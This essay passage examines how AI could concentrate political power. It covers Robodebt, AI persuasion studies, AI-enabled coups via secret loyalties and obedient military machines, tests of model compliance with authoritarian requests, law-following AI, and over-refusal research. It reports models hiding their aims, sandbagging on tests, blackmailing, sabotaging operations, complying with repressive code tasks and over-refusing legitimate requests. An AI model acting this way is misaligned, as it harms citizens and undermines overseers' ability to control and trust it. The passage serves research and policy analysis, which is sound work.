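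The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work and spends the other six months on benefits, truthfully reporting zero income each fortnight. The system averages her pay over the whole year to A$1,000 a fortnight and treats that amount as income she failed to report while on benefits. Officials used to investigate about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves. The automated system could send out that many notices in a week.

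When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was not consistent with the law. The government did not concede this in court until November 2019.

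Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for anyone to understand, and ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time. It therefore passed the reversal test, yet it ran for more than three years. The test shows whether people are able to take back control, but not whether they will want to. Officials had little reason to want to while the scheme was bringing in money and the people it accused bore the burden of proof. The scheme also had no clerks checking files, who might have seen that the woman had been out of work.

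### Whether people would hand over control willingly

Many people say they would give machines political power. In *European Tech Insights 2021*, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans overall, 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were opposed. In China 75 per cent supported the idea, and in the United States 60 per cent opposed it.

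The question combines two proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians might have agreed to it. Saying yes also had no consequences. The answers are better evidence of how little people trust their representatives than of how they would vote if an algorithm were really on the ballot. Still, a government that wanted to delegate more to machines could expect less resistance than one might think.

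Voters can correct delegation only if their opinions are to some extent their own, and several experiments in 2025 tested how far AI can change those opinions. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it had 81 per cent higher odds than a human debater of increasing agreement with its side, which means it did better in about 64 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Without this information, it did about as well as people.

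*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, reports tests of chatbots on voters in real elections. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada, with 1,530 participants, and Poland, with 2,118, the chatbots moved voters who opposed the candidate being promoted by about 10 points.

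*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, is a much larger study that tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the person mattered much less, which is hard to reconcile with the debate experiment. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

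These effects are large for political persuasion, where a television advertisement often changes very few minds. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters are unlikely to do. Rival parties can also use the same models, so some of the effects would cancel out. The experiments are most worrying for a society in which people already ask one or two systems for most of their news and advice, because whoever trained those systems would not have to recruit people to talk to them.

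### Rule that nobody can understand

Some philosophers would object to an automated government even if it awarded contracts honestly and paid the correct benefits. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that the legitimacy of public decisions depends on the procedure as well as the results. In his view, people should be able to take part in the procedure and understand the reasons for it, so algorithms that nobody can follow threaten legitimacy even if they produce better decisions than officials do. He doubts that people can keep such systems out of government or make them understandable enough.

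Seth Lazar makes a related argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. In a democracy, citizens have to be able to find out whether those with power have a right to use it, and whether they use it for proper purposes and by proper procedures. Citizens can't do this if the power works through a system that nobody can explain. So Lazar thinks the government owes an explanation to the whole community, not only to the person whose benefits it has stopped. A woman who gets the right payment from such a system has no complaint about the amount, but neither she nor anyone else can tell whether she got it for a lawful reason.

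People already live under decisions they don't understand. Few voters could follow a central bank's reasons for setting an interest rate, and nobody can directly observe a judge's reasoning. We accept the bank's decisions because parliament created it, gave it a goal, can compare its results with that goal and can change the law. Parliament could authorise an opaque machine in the same way, and citizens would control it by deciding whether to keep it.

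This answer works for some machines, but outside economists can check a central bank's reasoning, and voters learn something from their disagreements even if they can't follow the details. An opaque machine would need a substitute for this scrutiny, such as tests of its decisions by people who did not build it. Parliament also has to be able to dismiss the machine. If the country could not manage without the system that pays its pensions and balances its grid, a yearly vote to keep that system would mean very little, even if it passed by a large majority.

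## How obedient machines could settle which people rule

A country may be unable to dismiss a machine that pays its pensions and balances its grid. Rulers have always had much the same trouble with the people they depend on. A president can't personally arrest his opponents, guard the television station and collect the taxes, so he needs others to do these things on his orders. If enough of them stop, he loses power, even if he keeps his title for a while. A president who ordered drones to surround the parliament would depend on the drones in the same way.

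### Why rulers have needed other people

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in 2003, explains how this dependence shapes governments. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. This coalition may be a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship and millions of voters in a democracy.

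A ruler who needs the support of 500 generals and has a billion dollars to spend could give each general two million dollars. If he needed ten million voters instead, he could give each only 100 dollars, and he would probably do better to build hospitals that all of them can use. The theory predicts that rulers who need few supporters will look after those few and neglect everyone else. The generals get their millions because they could refuse to help. If machines replaced the soldiers and clerks, the winning coalition could shrink to the few people who instruct and maintain the machines.

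People have decided who ruled a superpower by refusing orders. In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, declared a state of emergency. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, went to the White House, then Russia's parliament building, and a mostly unarmed crowd built barricades around it.

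The plotters decided that the Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, would storm the building with the help of paratroopers, riot police, tanks and helicopters. Its commander, Viktor Karpukhin, and other officers went to look at the crowd, and he warned the planners that an assault would cause a bloodbath. Alpha never attacked, other units held back too, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. The officers probably held back both because they didn't want to kill hundreds of unarmed people and because they could see that the plotters might lose and leave them to take the blame.

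The Soviet plotters had far more soldiers than most successful coups have needed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, summarises an explanation from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview by Filan. Soldiers don't want to fight one another and want to be on the winning side, so plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. A typical method is to capture the radio station, announce victory and let everyone notice that nobody objects. Another is to call the generals together and tell them they have all already agreed.

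By this standard, the plotters of 1991 did badly. Their acting president's hands shook at a press conference, and that evening state television news showed Yeltsin addressing the crowd from the top of a tank. This gave soldiers who were waiting to see who would win good reason not to commit yet.

### Twenty units and one model

Suppose a coup needs 20 military units, and each obeys the order with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.2 per cent. If the units are instead machines that run the same model and respond identically to the same order, there is an 80 per cent chance that they all obey and a 20 per cent chance that they all refuse.

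Treating the units' decisions as independent is a simplification, because officers talk to each other and one unit's refusal encourages the next. Copies of a model may also behave differently if their cameras show them different things. Real armies, human or machine, would fall somewhere between the two cases. The number of units the coup needs also matters a great deal.

| Units needed, out of 20 | Chance that each unit obeys | Coup gets enough units if they are independent | Coup gets enough units if they share a model |
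|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 80% | 1.2% | 80% |
| Any 15 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Any 2 | 20% | 93% | 20% |
| Any 2 | 5% | 26% | 5% |

A shared model is dangerous when a plotter needs nearly everyone's help, because it removes the protection of many separate consciences. It can be safer when he needs only a few helpers. A large human army will probably contain two units willing to overthrow the government, even if nearly all the others are loyal. If an army runs on a single model and that model refuses, none of its units will take part.

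Singh's account suggests that two units may be enough, as long as the other 18 do nothing. Similarly, Davidson says in the interview with Filan that a plotter could win if a tenth of the military's machines were secretly loyal to him and the rest were designed to stay inactive in a confusing constitutional crisis. Inaction would help whoever moved first, though designers might think it the cautious choice for a machine that can't tell who the lawful president is.

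### How a few people could come to command the machines

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give a much fuller account of how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies or government AI projects. Their account concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They acknowledge that AI in April 2025 was far from that capable.

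To show how large such a workforce could be, they start from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10<sup>23</sup> calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If the AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies at once. That range is far too wide for planning, but even a million experts working without sleep would greatly help a plotter.

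He would first need the machines on his side. The simplest way is to have them obey him openly. Davidson and colleagues call this "singular loyalty" and don't expect it to happen by default, since courts, legislators and journalists will presumably pay close attention to armed robots. But a head of state has real authority over the army, and can argue that its machines should obey the commander-in-chief just as soldiers do. A threat of war would add pressure to deploy them quickly.

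In one of their scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. This can happen without anyone involved wanting a coup. The omission has no effect until the head of state gives an illegal order, which some of the robots then obey. Davidson says in the interview that it might even be legal in the United States to build robots that just obey the president. He thinks the Constitution is clearly intended to limit the president's control of the military, but it has no provision for a robot army.

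A plotter without such authority would need an AI system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a spy, who does the employer's work convincingly while working for someone else. They say the system would have to work out for itself what would help its master in situations nobody had planned for. This requires more than a hidden trigger, such as a code word that makes a model misbehave in a preset way.

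They consider company leaders the greatest risk here, particularly once AI systems do most AI research. A chief executive could tell these systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. An army might eventually buy a system descended from them. Its inspectors could test the system thoroughly and still miss a loyalty that several generations of very capable AI researchers had worked to conceal.

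Developers have already trained models to hide their aims, though Davidson and colleagues described this deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. In an experiment they cite, several teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. An army that buys a finished system and tests it from outside would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

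The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink, because the cost of developing the most advanced models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and governments may merge companies' work into a single national project. A small lead could also become a large one once AI can do AI research by itself. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first four months of fully automated research would bring as much progress as three years did before. If so, a competitor four months behind would be like someone using GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely sustain a paragraph, against someone using ChatGPT.

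That estimate is for an unprecedented event, so it deserves little weight. Davidson and colleagues also list evidence against concentration. More than 20 groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. The computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so poorer developers can catch up after a delay. Davidson and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than the evidence for concentration. Catching up a year or two later would protect a country only if nobody attempted a coup in the meantime.

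Access could narrow inside AI companies too. Their employees have been able to use "helpful-only" models, which are versions without the usual refusals. If AI systems replace most of the researchers, fewer people will have a reason to use these versions, and a chief executive could claim to need them for his own work. He could then get help that the public version would refuse, and few colleagues would be left to notice.

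Each of these risks can increase the others. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal machines into the army, and which of the machines already there would probably support him. An executive whose AI staff openly obey him could have them create the secret loyalties. The loyal systems could then deliberately do badly on outsiders' tests to hide how capable they were.

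### Routes to a coup

Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded, though very few took place in mature democracies. Some needed hardly any troops. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that used 60 soldiers, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that used ten. They describe four ways a plotter could get the necessary force from machines, and propose a rule to block each one.

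| Route | How the plotter gets an armed force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The army's machines obey him even when his orders are illegal | No single person can command enough machines for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | The machines pass the army's tests but serve him | The army uses AI from several independent developers |
| Hacking | He takes over some of the army's machines and disables others | Developers use their best cyber AI to secure critical systems before releasing it widely |
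| Secret build-up | AI designs and builds weapons for him outside the army | Governments supervise the development of weapons |

The flawed command structure may be the easiest route to overlook, because the machines might refuse almost every illegal order in testing. A plotter who sounds out a colonel risks arrest, but with a private copy of the model he could try out orders and legal arguments for weeks. Suppose the model refuses a particular kind of order 80 per cent of the time, and he tries ten different justifications. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent. Parliament can't test colonels this way, but with its own copy it could find the weakness before the army buys the model.

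A private army has always been hard to build in secret because it takes a long time and many people, any of whom could talk. If AI and robots designed and manufactured the weapons, there might be no witnesses. A secret build-up doesn't require the state's army to have autonomous weapons, but it assumes very advanced AI and factories that nobody inspects.

AI could also help with older ways of gaining power. One is what political scientists call backsliding, in which a head of state dismantles the limits on his power from within, as has happened in Venezuela and Hungary. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could check the last ten years of every opponent's tax returns and leave its friends alone. It could also replace the electoral commission's staff with AI, so a minister who wanted voters struck off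 the roll would no longer have to find an official willing to do it.

In another scenario, the army keeps its human soldiers, but most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters hack the system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. On Singh's theory, this would have the same effect as broadcasting from the captured radio station, and would probably work better, because each officer would hear the news privately from a source he trusted.

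### What could prevent it

The safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose start with rules about what AI may do. They want developers to state in their model specs, and in their contracts with governments, that AI systems must follow the law and must not help anyone evade security or insert secret loyalties. Secret loyalties need a separate rule because inserting one may not be illegal. They also want governments to promise not to use AI for partisan purposes.

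Rules help only if the machines follow them, so developers would have independent groups try to make the models assist with a coup, and then fix any failures they find. This is hard because many steps towards a coup look like ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, for instance, and someone looking for a weakness in a computer system may intend to fix it. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose that developers keep records of how people use the models and look for patterns across many sessions.

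To prevent secret loyalties, they recommend giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review all the code. Right after training each model, developers would also take its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. They could store copies of the fingerprint in several places and check the model against them later. This would reveal any tampering done after training but not a loyalty introduced during training, so auditors would also need the training data and the code. All these measures have to work even against the company's most senior people, who can normally make exceptions for themselves.

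The other proposals would spread power. Developers would share strong AI with their auditors, the legislature and different parts of the government, so that a plotter would face opponents with equally good advice. Governments would avoid merging AI development into a single project unless necessary to reduce other risks.

A determined president could abolish many of these safeguards on his way to power. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think safeguards would still help. A government can't change a contract with a company by itself, for example, and other powerful people would resist losing their access. Davidson and colleagues also expect many plotters to be opportunists who would take power if it was easy but wouldn't spend years removing obstacles. This seems right about some people, though history has plenty of patient plotters. A president could also misuse the safeguards by putting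 his own allies in charge of AI companies while claiming to protect the country from disloyal ones.

### Objections to the scenario

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that much of the case depends on AI that did not exist when they wrote. But loyal machines in the army would not have to be brilliant. In the interview, Davidson describes a president who pushes through the adoption of obedient drones during a confrontation with China. The plan is obvious, so the president doesn't need clever advice, only machines that can do soldiers' work and enough political support to decide whom they obey.

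Davidson points out that a company would find this much harder than a head of state would. The company would have to keep its model's loyalty to it secret, since someone could discover it years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. An army would also have hundreds of different systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and the company's model would have to make all of it controllable without alerting the contractors who review the designs. Armies already look for foreign sabotage of this kind. Davidson thinks the task may be impossible, so the open route through a head of state looks like the more serious danger.

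The rest of society might refuse to cooperate with a usurper. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread dissatisfaction with how it governed. Soldiers who seize a parliament building still need other people to run the country's hospitals and factories. AI that could do most jobs would weaken this defence, for the same reason that it would weaken strikes and boycotts under gradual disempowerment. Until then, even a usurper with loyal drones would need electricians and could not rely on them to come to work.

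One objection is that the plotter might lose his new power to the machines. Filan argues that a company that made a model secretly loyal would have learned that models can hide their goals very well, and should wonder whether this one was hiding goals of its own. He suggests that even a chief executive who was 95 per cent sure of the model's loyalty should hesitate, because he already has a comfortable life and would be taking a one in 20 chance of causing an AI takeover.

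Davidson replies that the ability to deceive is different from the inclination. A model that has learned to pass the tests its trainers showed it may still fail tests it has never seen, so the company might have good evidence that the model is on its side. And if the company was about to release the model anyway, it had already accepted some risk. Filan answers that a coup would require spreading the model faster and giving it more power than the company had planned. Davidson concedes that this would deter a company that was already worried about the model.

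So the objection probably deters careful plotters but offers little protection against the others. Davidson and colleagues expect that a coup using machines that only pretended to be loyal might still succeed for a while, until the machines took power themselves. The new ruler would struggle to stop them, because he would have replaced the people who could have refused his orders, and those people could also have helped him switch the machines off.

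### Whether the machines would comply

All of this assumes that machines would do what a plotter asked. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall reports a test of five leading models in March 2026, using 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of historical dictatorships, such as building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation or finding a company's critics in its user data. The requests had six levels of difficulty. The easiest were direct, and harder versions used euphemisms, documents or conversations of several turns. Other AI models scored each response from 1 to 5, in rotation so that no model judged itself, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as resistance.

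Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. xAI's Grok 4 complied with about half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 refused, for example, to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify their organisers by facial recognition. Grok 4 designed a reform that would end judges' independence while appearing to modernise the courts. The differences show that the technology doesn't make compliance inevitable, but a plotter can choose the model that suits him.

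At the hardest level, the differences nearly disappeared. Hall asked for a routine change to a computer program, and only the surrounding code made the program's purpose clear. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to people the program had identified as critics of the company. In another case, Claude made the requested change but said it had a significant concern. In a rare refusal, it declined to improve code for finding and disrupting political dissidents.

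This result is more worrying than the results for direct requests are reassuring, because someone running a coup would not need to tell a machine that it was helping with one. They could ask it for what looked like maintenance, such as updating the drones' maps, correcting an error in the list of people to detain and restarting the cameras around parliament. Human clerks also miss the purpose of their work when they see only a small part of it, but the models in Hall's test had information that showed the purpose. Hall describes this as a failure to evaluate the systems the models were contributing to, and suggests that developers could train them to do better.

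The test has limits, most of which Hall points out himself. He had not yet compared the AI judges' scores with human ones, and judges that recognise authoritarian purposes as poorly as the tested models did might score the answers too leniently. He gave the models no standing instructions, while a company or an army would. The figures also describe particular models, and developers have since released newer ones. The comparison between direct and hidden requests is probably more reliable than any single percentage, because the same models and judges produced both results.

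Hall did not put the same requests to people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) did compare people with machines, but in a much milder situation. Participants saw ten rolls of a die that nobody else could see, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would bring about 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes would bring 60.

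About 95 per cent of the people who reported their own die rolls were honest. Among those who delegated the reports to a machine, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports when they had to write down what it should report for each number. This fell to about half when they chose its training data, and to about 15 per cent when they only had to set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. People were evidently more willing to cheat when they didn't have to give explicit instructions to do so. A ruler might likewise find it easier to tell a machine to restore order by morning than to tell an officer to shoot at a crowd.

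The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for human agents as well as machines. They recruited 975 other people to carry out the instructions, and gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and later to three other models. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying. The machines overwhelmingly complied. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than humans, so the difference in cheating came mainly from how the agents responded.

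Köbis and colleagues found that warnings reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, added to the user's own instructions. This is also the hardest to apply widely, because someone has to foresee each task and write a ban for it. A plotter who writes the instructions himself would leave the ban out.

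In this study, people turned down money to avoid a small wrong that nobody could have traced to them. Coup plotters have had to overcome this sort of reluctance. But participants could gain at most a few cents per roll by cheating, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show that half of all soldiers would refuse to join a coup, or that no newer machine would refuse.

People do not reliably refuse harmful orders. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, where each volunteer faced the experimenter's authority alone, 26 of 40 continued to the highest setting, 450 volts. When two more actors posed as fellow volunteers and refused to go on, only four of 40 volunteers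 continued to the end. Seeing others refuse may also have helped in Moscow, where each unit that held back made it easier for the next to do the same.

Researchers have also put language models in the place of Milgram's volunteers. The results are hard to interpret because the experiment is so famous that a model's training data almost certainly describes how the volunteers behaved and how people judged them. A better test would keep the small steps and the insistent authority but change the story. Hall's longer conversations come fairly close to this. When he spread his requests over several turns, Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them, Grok 4 resisted far fewer than when he asked directly, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with every one.

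These experiments tested models as their developers released them, or nearly so. Hall notes that his test can't show what somebody with special access inside a government or an AI company could get a model to do. Karpukhin's superiors had to accept his refusal because they had no time to find and train another Alpha Group. A president who controlled the training of his machines could change a model that refused and give the order again.

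## Whether machines should obey, follow the law or refuse on moral grounds

Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals, so somebody has to decide in advance what it should refuse and who may change that. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) shows how much can depend on this with the example of a general who is planning a coup. An AI system is managing the general's project to build up a new army regiment, and he tells it to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law.

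An obedient machine would build the regiment. A law-following machine would refuse if the order broke a law it had to follow. An ethical machine, meaning one that acts on its own judgement of right and wrong, would refuse if it thought the order was wrong. It might also warn somebody or secretly sabotage the work. The table assumes that training has succeeded, so each machine behaves as its designers intended.

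| Design | What it prevents | What it permits | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Machines acting on plans of their own | Any wrong its commander orders | Whoever gives the orders |
| Law-following | Orders that break the law | Wrongs that are legal | Whoever makes the law or settles what it means |
| Ethical | Wrongs that no law forbids | Anything it mistakenly thinks is right | The machine, and the people who trained its judgement |

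The case for obedience is that if an obedient machine makes a mistake, people can correct it by telling it to stop. The machine might even refuse to help a general form a private regiment, if the defence minister outranks him and has forbidden private regiments. But the minister could then order one himself. Whoever is at the top of the chain of command would have an army with no officers who might doubt their orders after seeing the crowd they were sent to confront.

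MacAskill and Davidson give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who did not simply obey. In 1983 he received a satellite alert that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report an attack, and a machine that only followed protocol would have done so. A report would very likely have led to full retaliation. Petrov correctly judged that the alert was a false alarm and did not pass it on.

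Another of their examples shows how letting machines act on such judgements can backfire, even when the judgement may be right. An army uses a model with an exemplary character, which reasonably comes to believe that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the developer of building a dangerous ideological weapon, and the army switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

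The law-following machine, which seems like a sensible compromise, builds the regiment in MacAskill and Davidson's example. Its rules forbid it to break the law itself, but nobody thought to forbid it to create other machines that would. A legislature could close this gap with one sentence if someone noticed it before the general exploited it.

### AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, makes the fullest case for the law-following design. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and follow the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. An AI henchman would still obey any law that wasn't worth breaking, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because getting caught with the drugs would be far worse than arriving late.

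AI henchmen would have several advantages over human accomplices. They would not testify against their boss in return for a shorter sentence, and he could erase their memories. They might also hide their crimes from him, so that he could truthfully say he knew nothing. This could appeal to people who wouldn't explicitly ask for a crime, like the participants who cheated more when they only had to set a dial. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for henchmen, because every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to somebody.

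O'Keefe and colleagues connect the contrast to an old one in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because he wants to know what the courts will do to him. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. The amoral official in the electoral office is a bad man in Holmes's sense. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could accept a rule in Hart's sense, but O'Keefe and colleagues think developers could at least design it to act as if it did.

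They are most worried about machines in government, because the law restrains governments largely by restraining the people who work for them. Officials can go to prison, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president orders military AI agents to assassinate a rival candidate, and the agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Two dissenting justices warned in 2024 that the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity could protect a president who gave such an order, though lawyers dispute that reading. The order would still be unlawful, and human soldiers would have to refuse it. If machines replaced the soldiers and no court could punish the president, little would protect the candidate unless the machines refused too.

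Replacing an official with a machine can also leave the people it harms with no one to sue. Suppose a prisoner needs medicine every day to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner suffers permanent damage. In the United States, he could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and forged the same note, he might get nothing, because the statute that allows such suits applies only to persons, the medical staff acted in good faith, and some states are almost immune from lawsuits.

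O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have many rights and few duties. An AI agent would have duties and no rights, which they think makes sense because the agent can read a statute and adjust its behaviour. Fines after the event would do little to deter a government that is immune from most lawsuits, so they propose requiring government agencies to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it for sensitive work.

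They don't want agents to obey every law, because refraining from murder and respecting the constitution matter much more than not jaywalking. They would start with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules about compensating people for harm. They leave open how much legal risk an agent may take and are unsure whether private users should have to use law-following agents at all.

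An agent also needs a way to decide what the law requires when this is unclear. It could rely on its own reading, but it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore any chance of winning by bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. Many questions about a government's powers also never reach a court.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to the developers' own values mainly because they think law is more legitimate. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, and critics suspected that the company was building its politics into its products. AI developers are a small and unusual group whom nobody elected. Elected legislatures make laws, people mostly agree on where to find them, and courts settle disputes about what they mean, but no court settles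 disputes about ethics in the same way. The researchers don't claim that law should be the only limit, or that machines shouldn't also reason about morality.

### Whether machines would really follow the law

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal half of this proposal. Spanish courts can already fine investment funds and communities of property owners, although neither is a legal person. British authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar and need a regulator's permission to operate. An AI agent could likewise have a tax number, a pool of money to pay damages and a licence that a regulator could withdraw.

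The technical half of the argument is weaker, because choosing a more legitimate standard doesn't make it easier to train a machine to follow it. Hernandez Delgado cites Anthropic's blackmail tests, which eventually covered 16 leading models. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it. A law is also an explicit instruction, so it may not do much better. The worry is "performative compliance", where an agent learns to follow the law only while someone is checking, as the amoral official does.

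A study that Hernandez Delgado cites offers some evidence on the other side. Researchers gave eight models 322 requests to help violate the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians, and most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of them. But the requests were blatant, and Hall's test of requests for help with repression suggests that models do far worse when only the context shows what a task is for. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants repeated tests in varied and hostile conditions, and monitoring once an agent is in use. This is consistent with O'Keefe and colleagues' admission that present training can't guarantee lawful behaviour, but it weakens their proposal to test agents before use, since an agent could pass and then behave differently afterwards.

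A further problem is deciding what counts as following a law. Suppose parliament forbids any officer to command more than one regiment, and a general gets around the limit by registering ten regiments in his cousins' names. A machine that follows only the letter of the law would help him. To refuse, it would have to consider the law's purpose, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disputes about values that relying on the law was supposed to avoid.

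That seems only partly right. The machine has to understand that parliament feared private armies, but it doesn't need its own opinion on whether they are bad. Judges often work out the purpose of laws they dislike, and a higher court can correct them. Following the spirit of the law does require judgement, but a narrower kind than deciding what would be best for the country.

### Unjust and captured laws

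A machine that always follows the law protects people only as well as the law does. Hernandez Delgado notes that laws can lag behind society and reflect the biases of dominant groups. Worse, someone who wants unlimited power can change the law first. In March 1933, with communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and Nazi stormtroopers in the chamber, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. A law-following machine might have refused to help intimidate the deputies. Once the act had passed, the machine would have had to decide whether the cabinet's decrees were law, and most German judges treated them as law.

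A usurper might not even need a new statute, because the American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent in that branch could reject such an interpretation, but don't answer. Their proposal depends heavily on the answer. If the army's machines must accept the president's view of the law, they will obey him on the questions where a refusal would matter most. If they needn't accept it, someone else has to tell them what the law is.

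That could give a court enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one district judge changing how every law-following agent in the country reads a statute. The judge might be honest but have unusual views, which would take effect everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from the whole country. This would make it harder to capture the machines through one court, although a president who had appointed most of the judges would still have a good chance of capturing them.

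### Machines that defend bad rules

People who live under an unjust rule may ask a machine to help them get round it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how AI models respond to such requests. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round various rules. In the control cases, the rule was just and a good model should refuse. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody applied it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and housing associations. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship.

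Automatic checks removed cases in which a moderate, impartial observer could plausibly defend the rule, or in which the method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. Pattison and colleagues then sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, two of them with reasoning switched off. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, a summary in the researchers' newsletter, reports more than 23,000 responses. Another model classified them without being told which model wrote each one.

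When the rule was bad, the models gave no usable help 75.4 per cent of the time, though they discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases. Many suggested complaining through official channels, which is unsuitable for someone hiding from officials. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about whether a rule is legitimate, but that this reasoning does not determine whether they refuse.

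"Blind" is a slight exaggeration, because the models helped with 24.6 per cent of the requests about bad rules and only 4.2 per cent of those about good ones, so they could evidently tell the difference to some extent. A model also has only the user's account. A tenant who says that her landlord changed the rules retroactively may be lying or mistaken, and the model can't ask the landlord. The test reduces this problem by putting the necessary facts in the request, but training models to accept every such story would help a lot of dishonest people too. Grok may illustrate this, since it helped far more often than the other models, but Philosophy of Computing reports that it also helped far more people to evade good rules.

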